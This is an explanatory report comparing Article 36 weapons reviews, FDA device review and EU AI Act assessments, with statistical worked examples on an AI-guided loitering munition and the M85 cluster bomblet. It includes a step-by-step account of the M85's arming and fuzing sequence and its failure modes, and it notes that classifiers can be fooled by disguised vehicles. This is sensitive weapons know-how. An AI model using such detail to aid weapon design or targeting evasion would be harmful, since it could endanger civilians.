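# How legal reviews test the safety features claimed for weapons, medical devices and AI systems

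## The claims, the three reviews and the numbers they rest on

A safeguard claim is a statement that a feature of a product limits the product's harm enough for deployment to be lawful. Armies and arms makers make such claims about weapons, device companies about medical tests, and software companies about systems that sort people. In each field the law requires a review before deployment. States examine their own new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines many medical devices before companies may sell them. Before anyone sells a high-risk AI system in the European Union or puts it into service, the system will have to go through a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements.

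The weapons example is the M85, a small bomblet that artillery shells and rockets scatter over an area. Some bomblets always fail to explode, and these duds lie on the ground until somebody disturbs them. The M85 has a self-destruct device, a delayed back-up that should set off the bomblet if the impact fuze does not. In 2007, while governments were negotiating a ban on cluster munitions, several states and manufacturers argued that such devices kept the failure rate (the share of bomblets that become duds) below 1% or 2%, and that the treaty should exempt bomblets fitted with them. King, Dullum and Østern (2007), in *M85*, checked that argument against strike sites in Lebanon and rejected it. The treaty followed in 2008. Lithuania made a version of the same claim in September 2024, when it gave notice that it was leaving the treaty. Norwegian People's Aid, a humanitarian group that clears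 unexploded munitions, rebutted the claim in *Notice of Re-Release* (2025), which it attached to a new issue of the 2007 study.

In medicine, the company IDx built a program that examines photographs of the retina for damage from diabetes and determines whether to refer the patient to a specialist, without a clinician interpreting the image. Such a program can miss eye disease and falsely reassure the patient. IDx cited the program's measured accuracy in response to that risk, and the FDA allowed its sale in 2018. In the AI industry, IntelliVision advertised its face-recognition software as free of gender and racial bias. Face recognition that makes more errors on some groups exposes them to false suspicion, so freedom from bias would remove one reason to keep the software off the market.

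All of these arguments take the same steps: the product can do serious harm, the feature keeps the harm small, and therefore the product may go into use. The claim about the feature is factual and usually comes with a number, but the legal conclusion also requires somebody to decide how small is small enough. That decision can have a weak basis. Richard Moyes of the group Landmine Action, whom King and colleagues cite, suspected that the 1% limit for bomblets was simply the lowest failure rate that producers thought they could reach in tests.

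### Three meanings of "discrimination"

People in all three fields use the word "discrimination", and they mean different things by it.

When a maker says that a missile discriminates, the claim is that the missile can tell a tank from a bus. This ability helps an army meet the duty of distinction in the law of war, which is to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. But having the ability is not the same as meeting the duty, because the law also protects a soldier who has surrendered or lies wounded, and that soldier may look like any other to a sensor.

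In medicine, diagnostic discrimination is how well a test separates people who have a condition from people who do not, so more of it is better. In equality law and most discussion of AI, discrimination is something to avoid. This report uses the narrower term "group bias" for a difference in a system's error rates between groups of people, such as those of different skin colour or sex.

A diagnostic test can distinguish well between people with and without a disease overall and still be biased against one group. Suppose a test catches 97% of true cases in a group that accounts for nine tenths of all cases, and 77% in a group that accounts for the rest. It catches 95% of cases overall, but a patient from the smaller group can't tell from that figure that the test misses 23% of cases in their group.

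### Who reviews the claim

Under Article 36, each state judges its own weapons. *Legal Review of New Weapons*, a guide from the International Committee of the Red Cross, says the review must come before deployment, and the treaty text also covers study and development. *SIPRI Compendium on Article 36 Reviews* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) collected the procedures of nine countries and found little uniformity. In the Netherlands the Minister of Defence makes a decision that binds the armed forces, in Belgium a commission only advises the Chief of Defence, and in Sweden an independent delegation gives a non-binding approval or disapproval. The office that wants the weapon supplies the evidence, much of it from the manufacturer, though reviewers can ask for more. Dutch reviewers never accept a manufacturer's assurance that a weapon is lawful. They do not usually review reliability, because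 the procurement process covers it, whereas Germany asks for a statement on reliability at the outset. Legal reviewers could therefore examine a claim about a low failure rate closely in one country and not at all in its neighbour. Ministries mostly keep the results internal, although Sweden releases unclassified records on request. New Zealand and the Netherlands have no formal appeal, and in Sweden only the authority that asked for the review can appeal.

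A separate agency, the FDA, judges medical devices. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), the FDA sorts devices into three risk classes, which largely determine what a company must show before sale. Most AI devices have gone through 510(k) clearance, which is for devices substantially equivalent to one already lawfully sold. De Novo classification is for new kinds of low- or moderate-risk devices, and premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence, is for the highest-risk class. The company supplies the evidence in every case. The FDA publishes its decisions, usually with a summary, and keeps a public list of about 1,450 authorised AI-enabled devices. A company can ask more senior FDA officials to review a decision against it, and anyone can petition the FDA to reconsider a device. The FDA judges a device as it stands on one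 date, which suits devices that stay the same, such as scalpels, better than software that changes. Since 2022, the law has let companies submit a plan for future changes along with the device and then make those changes without a new application.

The EU's AI Act leaves much of the judging to the company. The provider, broadly the firm that develops the system and sells it under its own name, first decides whether the system counts as high-risk, a category that includes many tools for hiring, education, credit and policing. If it does, the provider must complete a conformity assessment before sale. For most of the uses that the Act lists, the provider does the assessment itself, using its own technical documentation. For some systems, the assessment is done by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has designated for third-party assessment. Most high-risk systems are listed in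 an EU database, which does not include the technical documentation. Anyone can complain to a national market surveillance authority, which can demand the documentation and order a product off the market. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026) records that the European Commission proposed to stop making providers register systems they had judged not to be high-risk, that telecoms companies welcomed the idea, and that the EU's data protection authorities opposed it.

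No provider has yet had to pass the EU assessment, because an amendment pushed the dates back. The amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products. One reason for the delay was a lack of harmonised standards. Once the EU's Official Journal cites one of these European technical standards, a provider that meets it is presumed to comply with the law. By October 2026 only one had appeared, on quality management.

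| | Article 36 review | FDA device review | AI Act conformity assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The state that wants the weapon | A government agency | The provider for most listed uses, a notified body for some systems |
| When | From study or development onward, before use | Before sale, and again for many later changes | Before sale or first use, and again after substantial changes |
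| Who supplies the evidence | The military office and the manufacturer; reviewers may seek tests | The company | The provider |
| What the public sees | Usually nothing | The decision, usually with a summary | A database entry for most listed uses |
| Who can challenge the result | Rarely anyone; in Sweden, the authority that asked | The applicant, by internal review; anyone, by petition | Market surveillance authorities; anyone, by complaint to them |

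In all three systems, the party that wants the product in use supplies most of the evidence, so outside checking is valuable. Weapons reviews offer the least of it, and secrecy makes it hard to know how many states comply. *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review* (Buchan, 2026) cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 countries known to review new weapons, although the Protocol has more than 170 parties. The United States and Israel are not parties but do conduct reviews. One state's approval also does not settle the matter for another. According to the UK government's *UK weapon reviews* (2016), Britain examines a weapon afresh even when another country's forces already use it.

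In 2016, the campaign group Article 36 and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic listed practices that weapons reviewers could borrow from other regulators. These included publishing some results, giving independent bodies a part in enforcement, and reopening a review when new evidence of harm appears. Belgium's rules already require a new look at the advice if relevant information turns up later. But that information has to reach the commission, whose papers circulate only among officials who need to know.

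### What an accuracy figure tells the user

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. A person acting on a positive result also needs the positive predictive value, which is the share of positive results that are correct. It depends on the base rate, the share of true cases among everything tested.

If a classifier with 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity screens 1,000 people, of whom 20 are true cases, it correctly flags 19 of the 20 and wrongly flags 49 of the other 980. Only 19 of the 68 flagged people are true cases, so the classifier's positive predictive value is 28%. A maker can truthfully advertise the 95% figures while the user finds that about seven in ten alarms are false.

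The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × base rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The arithmetic is easier to follow in odds. A positive result multiplies the odds of a true case by sensitivity ÷ (1 − specificity), which here is 0.95 ÷ 0.05, or 19. The odds before the test were very low, at 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. A positive result raises them to 19 to 49.

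If half of the 1,000 people were true cases, the same classifier would flag 475 correctly and 25 wrongly, giving a positive predictive value of 95%. To reach 95% with only 20 true cases, it would have to cut its false flags from 49 to one, which requires a specificity of 99.9%. Prevalence affects weaker tests just as strongly. *How to Ease the Pain of Taking a Diagnostic Point of Care Test to the Market*, a guide to developing evidence for such tests, gives an example with 90% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Its positive predictive value is 82% where half the people have the condition and 19% where one in twenty does. The guide advises never comparing two devices by predictive value unless the condition was equally common in both trials.

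The same arithmetic applies to a weapon. A hypothetical missile seeker recognises 95% of tanks and correctly ignores 95% of other vehicles. On a road with 20 tanks and 980 civilian cars and buses, it would attack 19 tanks and 49 civilian vehicles if it engaged everything it identified as a tank. A false alarm in a screening clinic usually leads to a second examination, but this seeker would attack without a second check. Real seekers may do much better or worse than 95%, but a claim about how well they recognise tanks means little without an estimate of how many other vehicles will be on the road.

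Sensitivity alone is even less informative, because a maker can increase it by lowering the cut-off, the score at which the system raises an alarm. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* gives a real example from prostate-cancer testing, in a sample of 2,162. At a low cut-off, the test detected 98% of those with the disease (its sensitivity) but also flagged 84% of those without it (a specificity of 16%).

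Makers often report the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well a system separates true cases from non-cases across all possible cut-offs. It equals the chance that the system scores a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect ranking. AUC does not depend on the base rate (how common true cases are) or on the cut-off the user sets, so most of the alarms from a system with a high AUC can still be false.

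### What a clean test record proves

Safeguard claims often rest on tests in which no failure occurred, such as a clinical study with no serious adverse events or a range test with no duds. Suppose the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)ⁿ, which, for small p, falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A true rate above 3/n would therefore have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time, so statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

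So 300 trials without a failure support a claim that the failure rate is below 1%, and 30 support only "below 10%". A maker needs 3,000 to support "below 0.1%". One failure raises the upper bound on the rate to roughly 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so 300 trials are no longer enough to support "below 1%".

Drug regulators use this rule, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* extends it to subgroups, where the bound is looser because there are fewer people. A trial with 3,000 participants and no harm puts the bound at 0.1% for the whole group. If only 60 of them were over eighty, the bound for that subgroup is 5%. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding zero events means little unless the researchers looked hard for them and followed enough people for long enough. This warning applies equally to weapons and software.

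King and colleagues report that Norway's 2006 trial of the M85 left 104 duds among 9,408 bomblets, a failure rate of 1.11%. The test was very large for the field, but even if every bomblet counts as an independent trial (n = 9,408), the 95% range runs from about 0.9% to 1.3%, which includes the 1% limit that some states wanted to write into law. The real uncertainty is wider because bomblets from one shell share a firing charge, which affects how many fail, so the trials were not fully independent.

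The sample for the self-destruct device was far smaller. The bomblets fell on hard gravel, where impact fuzes tend to work well, so the back-up device was needed only 35 times. It failed in nine of them. Even if it had never failed, the upper bound on its failure rate would have been about 9%, because there were so few trials.

Even with a low failure rate, a product that is used many times can do a great deal of harm. Norwegian People's Aid calculates that the cluster munitions used over southern Lebanon in 2006 would have left roughly 40,000 duds even if all of them had achieved a 1% failure rate.

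### Why a result may not hold elsewhere

The base rate is the most predictable change between a trial and ordinary use, and anyone who knows the new rate can redo the calculation. Changes in sensitivity, specificity or the failure rate itself are harder to account for, because no formula predicts them. Introductory statistics encourages some complacency about these changes. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, for example, treats sensitivity and specificity as stable for practical purposes and adds in brackets that study design and population can shift them. For safeguard claims, that caveat matters more than the rule. *TRIAGE*, a framework for assessing clinical AI, is more cautious and advises that such measures tend to be specific to the data that produced them and cannot truly represent how a model will behave in real populations.

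Physical conditions can change a result substantially. King and colleagues put the M85's failure rate in Lebanon at around 10%, about nine times the Norwegian test figure, even though conditions were generally favourable for the bomblet. Soft or overgrown ground, which cushions the impact, would probably have raised the rate further.

Buchan describes several problems specific to software in AI weapons, most of which also apply to AI used in clinics and hiring offices. A system trained on limited or biased data may behave unpredictably in unfamiliar surroundings. If it keeps learning after the test, it will differ from the system the reviewers examined. Opponents can also trick it, for instance by altering a school bus so that a classifier identifies it as a military transport. And since developers often cannot explain why a neural network gives the answers it does, a good record in telling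 combatants from civilians may, in Buchan's phrase, be "more luck than judgement". Reviewers who know only that a safeguard worked in the test, and not why, cannot reason about whether it will work in different conditions.

### Four questions for each case

Any safeguard claim, whether about a bomblet, a scanner or a piece of software, raises the same four questions.

1. What exactly was claimed? For the M85, some sources gave a failure rate below 1% and others a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which leaves out duds whose fuzes had not armed. The two figures describe the same bomblet.
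2. What evidence did the reviewer require? A reviewer may insist on a trial, accept a comparison with an older product, or take the maker's file as it comes.
3. How close was the test to real use? The answer covers the ground or the clinic, the people or vehicles present, the base rate, and how often the test put the safeguard itself to work.
4. What happened when outside evidence arrived? Deminers, independent researchers and users may find a different number from the maker's, and the reviewer may then reopen the decision, restrict the product, or leave things as they are.

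## How an Article 36 review would test an AI-guided weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The review covers the Protocol and every other rule of international law that binds the state, so two states bound by different rules can properly reach different answers about the same weapon.

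Buchan reads Article 36 as barring a state from fielding a weapon that would break the law wherever it was used, but allowing it to field one that would break the law only in certain settings, provided it keeps the weapon out of those settings. The second case is the more interesting one for AI-guided weapons.

Reviewers judge a weapon's normal or expected use, not its possible misuse. A rifle is a lawful weapon even though a soldier can murder a prisoner with it. The expected use of a rifle hardly needs stating, but reviewers need a detailed description for a weapon that recognises targets by software, because its error rate depends on the terrain, weather and traffic. An army that obtains approval for desert warfare and then fights in a city is using the weapon in conditions its reviewers did not examine.

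Reviewers also have to decide what counts as part of the weapon. The Netherlands and Switzerland have said that a targeting sensor installed as part of a missile system should be reviewed as part of that system. Buchan applies the same reasoning to Iron Dome, Israel's air-defence system, which identifies an incoming rocket, predicts whether it will hit a populated area and launches an interceptor. Buchan considers the components that do this to be one weapon because nothing interrupts the chain from detection to attack.

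It is less clear whether Article 36 covers software that only advises people. Israel used the programs Lavender and Gospel in Gaza to suggest people and buildings for attack, and officers made the final decision. Buchan counts both programs as "means" of warfare, which Article 36 covers. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so one country might review recognition software sold separately from the munition while another does not.

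### The legal tests in order

Reviewers first check whether any specific ban covers the weapon. Treaties prohibit chemical and biological weapons, blinding lasers and, for the states that have joined the relevant treaties, anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. No treaty bans a weapon for choosing its own targets. A loitering munition is a drone that circles over an area until it finds a target and then dives into it. One with an ordinary explosive warhead passes this test easily.

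The reviewer then applies the general rules. The Protocol forbids weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. This rule protects combatants and concerns what the warhead does to a human body, so guidance software seldom affects whether a weapon complies. The rule can still lead to conditions that are hard to meet. Buchan interprets it as barring the use of incendiary weapons against people but not against objects, and concludes that a reviewer should allow an autonomous incendiary weapon to attack only structures or vehicles with nobody present. A person or the software then has to establish that a vehicle is empty, which is much harder than recognising a vehicle.

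The Protocol also forbids weapons that are indiscriminate by nature, which nobody can aim at a specific military objective or limit in their effects as the law requires. The usual example is the German V-2 rocket, which could hit London but not a chosen building in it. Few modern weapons fail this test. A loitering munition that reliably finds tanks in an empty desert is not indiscriminate by nature, even if it performs badly in a town. It would fail only if there were no realistic setting in which its users could predict and limit what it hits.

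The rules on attacks are harder for reviewers to apply. Besides distinction, they include proportionality, which forbids an attack that would probably cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain, and precaution, which requires attackers to do everything feasible to reduce that harm. Commanders normally apply these rules because they know the situation on the day. But a commander who launches a loitering munition may not know which vehicle it will strike twenty minutes later, or who will be standing nearby. Some of the judgement therefore has to come earlier, when engineers write the software and officers set the search area.

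Buchan asks reviewers to consider whether a weapon makes these rules harder to obey. For the loitering munition, recognising vehicles is only part of obeying them. The law protects military ambulances, which may look like other army trucks. If a bus full of civilians has stopped next to a tank, the software can identify the tank correctly and the attack can still be unlawful. The law also requires attackers to call off an attack when they learn that the target is protected, so reviewers need to know whether an operator can stop the munition after launch.

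Lawyers disagree about one further test, the Martens clause, which leaves people under the protection of "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" where treaties are silent. Some lawyers treat the clause as a rule in its own right, which a weapon could break by killing people without a human decision. On this reading, a claim that the weapon is accurate would not answer the objection. Buchan finds too little support for this reading in state practice and treats the clause as a guide to interpreting other rules.

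### The evidence reviewers should ask for

The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) gives the standard list of evidence. It asks for a technical description of the weapon and its intended use, and for data on its performance, including the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, the size of the area the weapon affects, and whether its users can confine the effects to the target. It also asks for medical evidence on the injuries the weapon causes, how often they are fatal and whether doctors can treat them. Environmental evidence should show what damage to expect, how long it would last and whether it could be reversed.

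For an AI-guided munition with an ordinary warhead, performance matters most. The ICRC set no minimum number of trials or acceptable error rate, so reviewers must decide how much testing a claim needs. A summary from the maker is a poor basis for that decision, because reviewers need to know which vehicles appeared in the trials, who chose them, whether the maker left out any runs, and which software version was used.

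Buchan writes that lawyers reviewing a weapon need a "good grasp" of the technology, including how the developers trained it, and will often have to rely on technical experts, some of them from the company that built the weapon. The company's staff are then explaining their own test results to the people who are supposed to check them. Justin McClelland, whom Buchan quotes, warned in 2003 that sellers may make "impressive assertions concerning accuracy, effects, or even legality".

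The ICRC published its guide in 2006, before neural networks could reliably recognise vehicles. *Keeping up with conflict*, a 2019 article on weapons reviews in The Strategist, mentioned that an update was on the way. No revised edition seems to have appeared, and Buchan was still using the 2006 text in 2026.

### A worked example: fewer than 1 mistake in 1,000

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its loitering munition mistakes fewer than 1 in 1,000 civilian vehicles for military ones, a specificity above 99.9%. The claim does not cover how many military vehicles the munition misses, which matters more to the army than to civilians on the road.

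Under the 3/n rule, the maker needs about 3,000 independent trials with no mistakes. If there is one mistake, the maker needs about 4,700 trials, and if there are two, about 6,300.

Good systems often fail a test like this. A munition with a true error rate of 1 in 2,000, half the claimed rate, would still make at least one mistake in 3,000 trials 78% of the time. It would need a true error rate of about 1 in 28,000 to have a 90% chance of making no mistakes. A maker with a decent product therefore has a strong incentive to define loosely what counts as a trial.

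A proper trial is one encounter between the munition and one civilian vehicle, in flight, under realistic conditions. Thirty cars filmed for a hundred frames each give 3,000 images but far fewer than 3,000 trials. If the software recognises a white van correctly in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. Statisticians correct for this with the formula

effective trials = total looks ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

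where m is the number of looks at each vehicle and ρ is the correlation between looks at the same vehicle, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With 300 vehicles, ten looks at each and a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 looks are worth about 545 trials. A clean record then supports a claim of about 1 in 180, not 1 in 1,000. And since a test without mistakes gives no information about ρ, reviewers have to assume a value.

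The 3,000 trials also cover only the conditions in which they took place. If the army expects to use the munition over desert, farmland and towns, in clear weather, rain and dust, by day and by night, there are 18 combinations, and proving the claim separately for each takes 54,000 trials. If the maker instead spreads 3,000 trials evenly over the 18 combinations, each gets about 167, enough to support a claim of 1 in 56.

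A reviewer could pool results from the combinations if there were good reason to think the munition's error rate is the same in all of them. Engineers could sometimes use physics to justify that assumption for older sensors, but they often can't for a neural network, so they have to run more trials instead.

Decoys and disguises are harder to test for, because the enemy chooses them. The 3/n rule assumes that the vehicles in the test and those in the war are random samples from the same population. An enemy who finds a disguise that fools the software will keep using it, and the munition may be wrong every time. Trials with decoys can uncover particular weaknesses, but no number of trials can put an upper bound on the error rate against an enemy who can invent new disguises.

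A simulator can run 54,000 encounters overnight, including rare scenes that nobody could arrange on a test range. But a simulated record with no errors only bounds the error rate inside the simulator. To apply that bound to real roads, the maker has to fly enough real trials to show that simulated and real results agree, and for errors as rare as 1 in 1,000, that again takes thousands of flights.

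Even if the claim is true, reviewers have to work out what it would mean on the roads where the army expects to use the munition, and the law sets no acceptable figure for civilian vehicles attacked. If the army launched 200 munitions and each inspected 50 civilian vehicles, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 would lead them to attack about ten of the 10,000 vehicles inspected. The share of strikes that hit civilian vehicles also depends on the mix of traffic. On a road with one military vehicle for every 1,000 civilian ones, slightly more than half of the strikes would hit civilian vehicles if the munition recognised 90% of military ones.

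### Approval with conditions

A reviewer who has doubts about using the munition in towns can still approve it with limits on its use. Buchan gives the example of an unmanned vehicle with a machine gun that tells combatants from civilians accurately at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but does much worse at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle with a checklist that restricts it to the conditions in which it works. Australia's procedure expressly allows a reviewer to find a weapon "generally lawful" and attach considerations for its use.

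The reviewer might approve the loitering munition for use only over desert, in daylight and clear weather, within a fixed search area and time limit, and after a reconnaissance flight has found no civilian traffic. The maker would then have to prove its claim in one set of conditions instead of 18. This seems the most sensible use of a review, since 3,000 test flights in one setting are expensive but possible.

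Conditions on a weapon's use protect civilians only if they reach the person who launches it, which is why the ICRC recommends writing them into the rules of engagement or the operating procedures. A technical lock that stops the munition from arming outside its approved area is more dependable than a written instruction, but it also has to be tested. Reviewers may also require an operator to confirm every strike. This helps only if the operator has enough time and a clear enough picture to catch the system's mistakes, and people who watch a system succeed many times tend to stop checking it.

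Some systems need a warning because of what they are designed to do. Where's Daddy?, another Israeli program, tracks people to their homes after the military has marked them as targets. Buchan argues that its reviewer must warn commanders about the risk of excessive civilian harm, require a careful estimate of that harm before each attack, and prompt commanders to consider waiting or using a smaller munition. If no conditions would make its use lawful, the reviewer may have to conclude that the military can't field the system.

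### When the software changes

In Buchan's view, an approved weapon counts as new after a material change. A state does not need a new review when it fits a lighter airframe to save fuel, but it does when programmers alter software that defended its own networks so that it pursues attackers into the attackers' networks.

Retraining a recognition model is like the second example, although the munition looks the same afterwards. If the maker adds pictures of a new enemy truck and issues version 2, the 3,000 clean flights will have tested only version 1. Retraining can change any of the model's classifications, including those of civilian vans, which nobody meant to change. A maker who updated the model monthly and repeated the full test each time would need 36,000 trial flights a year for a single set of conditions.

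Makers are unlikely to repeat the full flight trial after every update. The practical alternative is to run each new version on recordings from earlier flights, which is cheap and will catch many new mistakes. But developers who check every version against the same recordings gradually fit the model to them, and the results start to overstate how well it performs. A reviewer could reasonably ask for tests on recordings after every update, some new flights with vehicles the developers have never seen, and a full new trial after larger changes.

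States and scholars differ on how often to review a weapon again. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life. Buchan thinks that Article 36 requires a new review only after a material change, or when the state's legal obligations change. *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (Vestner and Borgesano, 2025) argues that experience with cyber weapons, which also evolve after approval, can help states decide when a learning system needs another review. Under all of these views, somebody must decide which changes matter, and with a neural network that is difficult to know before testing the new version.

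### Who sits on reviews, and why the results stay secret

Article 36 prescribes no procedure, so national arrangements differ widely. Even a battlefield commander can carry out a review with a legal adviser, although Buchan doubts that the commander could get enough technical help to judge an AI system.

The United States and Israel are among the few states known to review new weapons, but neither is party to the Protocol, and it is uncertain whether they have a legal duty to conduct reviews. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law, the unwritten rules that bind every state. Israel calls reviews the best way to make sure that it uses only lawful weapons, without accepting a legal duty to conduct them. The ICRC argues that the duty to ensure respect for the Geneva Conventions requires even states outside the Protocol to review weapons.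 Buchan agrees in part, but argues that this duty would require a state to check a weapon only before fielding it, not during study and development, and only against the law of war.

States publish almost none of their review decisions. They classify them because a review describes what a weapon can do and where it fails, information that would help an enemy. Buchan accepts this security concern but adds that secrecy makes reviews uneven and raises doubts about whether states carry them out at all.

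Some governments have become more open about their review procedures. Australia has published its guide, six states proposed a set of good practices in 2022, and France has suggested that states exchange information about how they conduct reviews. But these steps don't reveal how a review handled any specific claim about a weapon.

It is therefore almost impossible to compile a record of which safeguard claims passed or failed Article 36 review. Even if states published their final decisions, gaps would remain, because a ministry may drop a doubtful design long before a formal decision, and a restriction may appear only in classified rules of engagement. Weapons that enter service with few known legal objections may have passed a strict review, a lax one or none.

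Britain's Brimstone missile, which entered service in 2005, is a partial exception because the restriction on it became public. Its radar compares vehicles on the ground with stored signatures and, according to the manufacturer, can pick out a tank and ignore a car or a bus. The crew can also limit its search to a chosen area. According to press accounts, the Royal Air Force could not use the radar mode in Afghanistan because the rules of engagement required a person to control the choice of target. In 2008 the manufacturer began converting several hundred missiles so that they could also follow a laser beam that a person points at the target. In 2011 British aircraft reportedly fired a salvo in the radar mode at an armoured column in the Libyan desert.

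In Afghanistan the army was fighting insurgents who had no tanks and moved among civilians. Even a perfect tank detector would have been of little use there, so the army did not need to show that the radar confused tanks with buses. The expected use in the Libyan desert was much closer to what the designers had in mind. Commanders narrowed the claim to fit the setting, as a conditional approval would, but the public accounts do not show whether the legal reviewers had anticipated this. The restriction may also have been a matter of policy rather than a legal judgement.

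### Whether testing can show that a weapon is lawful

Some states and scholars think that rigorous reviews under existing law are enough. They point out that the law has always regulated weapons by their effects rather than their inner workings. Some go further and expect machines to distinguish civilians from combatants better than soldiers do. The roboticist Ronald Arkin has long argued that a machine doesn't need to fire to protect itself, so it can wait for a clearer view when a frightened soldier would shoot.

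This claim compares the weapon's error rate with that of soldiers, but armies publish very little about how often soldiers mistake civilians for combatants. A fair test would have to show soldiers and machines the same scenes. Even if the machines made fewer mistakes on average, every copy of a model would have the same blind spot, whereas soldiers make different mistakes from one another. A disguise that fools one munition may therefore fool many others that use the same model.

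The ICRC doubts that testing is enough for systems whose users can't understand or predict their effects, and since 2021 it has asked states to ban them. In an August 2026 working paper, it also called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, and for limiting the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks (ICRC, 2026). A school where soldiers have taken up position is a military objective only because of how they use it, which a sensor may be unable to detect. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots also wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people.

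Defenders of reviews reasonably reply to the point about opacity that nobody can explain in detail how a soldier recognises a tank, and that the law has never required it. But armies have long experience of how soldiers fail, and they can question and punish a soldier afterwards. With a new model, reviewers have only the tests. Buchan accepts this difficulty but is more moderate than the ICRC, concluding that the technical experts must satisfy reviewers that the system is explainable, predictable and secure, and that where they can't, reviewers should impose strict conditions or refuse approval.

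The loitering munition figures support a position between the two camps. Testing can give good evidence about tanks and trucks in one kind of terrain, if the software version is fixed and there are no sophisticated decoys. It gives weak evidence about a system that moves between settings or changes every month, and it is unclear what a representative trial of telling fighters from farmers would contain. The case for relying on reviews therefore depends on the quality of the reviews states actually carry out, which nobody else can judge because they are secret.

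### Two more years of talks

Governments have discussed these weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms and has 128 parties. Its Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), delegates gave a group of government experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an instrument, but put off deciding whether it will be binding.

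Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed immediate negotiations. Around 100 countries backed binding rules (Farge, 2026, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*), but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the convention works by consensus. Russia argued that existing law already governs such weapons, while the United States preferred voluntary norms. The ICRC (2026) regretted the outcome. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called it a "significant achievement" but acknowledged that the glass might be half empty (ABC News, 2026, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*).

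The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an early draft for the experts to build on, would have states conduct legal reviews and reassess any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets. States should also test such weapons, using methods that include realistic simulations, and limit the types of target and the duration and area of an operation. One suggested measure is a mechanism that makes the weapon destroy or deactivate itself. The draft sets no acceptable error rate or minimum number of trials. States would share their review practices voluntarily, subject to national security and commercial secrecy.

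The group changed the wording before it adopted its report in September 2026. A United Nations transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), records that the chair replaced vague terms such as "substantially" with "material", the word Buchan uses for changes that trigger a new review. The chair also deleted a paragraph because some delegations would not accept the treaty word "shall", and "should" might have weakened states' existing duties. Armenia was pleased that legal reviews had stayed in the report. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey insisted that the references to human judgement and control created no standard beyond existing law.

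Any one of the 128 parties can block the next text as well. Some observers and former military officials told Farge that states should be ready to consider a separate process outside the convention. Governments started such a process for cluster munitions in 2007, after talks under the same convention had stalled.

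## The M85 bomblet and its self-destruct device

When that process began, few governments still defended the older bomblets, which have an impact fuze and no back-up. In *M85 study revisited*, a talk about the 2007 study she co-wrote, Østern recalls that states argued instead over newer bomblets with a self-destruct device. The M85 came to represent all of these newer bomblets. States and manufacturers widely regarded it as the most reliable design available, and it was the only one with a documented record in war, from Britain's use in Iraq in 2003 and Israel's in Lebanon in 2006.

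### How the M85 works

Israel Military Industries developed the M85 because the American bomblets of the time left so many duds. It weighs about 300 grams and is roughly four centimetres across. When it explodes, a copper cone forms a jet that can pierce ten centimetres of armour, and the steel casing breaks into fragments that are likely to kill anyone within ten metres. The shells that Israel used in Lebanon each held 49 bomblets, stacked with the fuze of one inside the hollow base of the next.

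The bomblet should work as follows:

1. A time fuze in the nose of the shell goes off 400 to 600 metres above the ground and fires a small charge, which pushes the bomblets out of the back. They keep the fast spin of the shell.
2. The spin throws a locking pin outward inside each bomblet. A ribbon unfurls in the air, and the drag on it unscrews the striker, the pin that will later hit the detonator.
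3. With both pins out of the way, the spin pushes a slide across until the detonator lines up with the main charge. The bomblet is now armed.
4. As the slide moves, a small hammer swings round and lights a delay fuse that burns for 15 seconds. This is the self-destruct device.
5. When the bomblet hits the ground, the striker falls onto the detonator and the bomblet explodes.
6. If it does not explode, the delay fuse should set off the detonator five to seven seconds later.

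The self-destruct device therefore backs up only step 5. If the ribbon tears or the slide jams, the bomblet never arms and neither fuze can work. Both fuzes also share one detonator, so a faulty detonator disables both. King and colleagues counted at least 20 ways for the bomblet to fail before it is armed. One common cause is the way the bomblets are packed. As a stack leaves the spinning shell, the base of one bomblet can scrape the fuze of its neighbour and crimp the slot the slide must move through.

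So some duds are unarmed because the sequence stopped before the end of step 3. Others are armed because both fuzes failed. The self-destruct device can reduce only the number of armed duds.

### Why one maker could quote 0.06%

In February 2007, Israel Military Industries told an Australian Senate committee that the M85 had a "hazardous dud rate" of 0.06%, which counts only armed duds. The company compared this with rates of 20% to 40% for American bomblets, but those rates evidently covered all duds.

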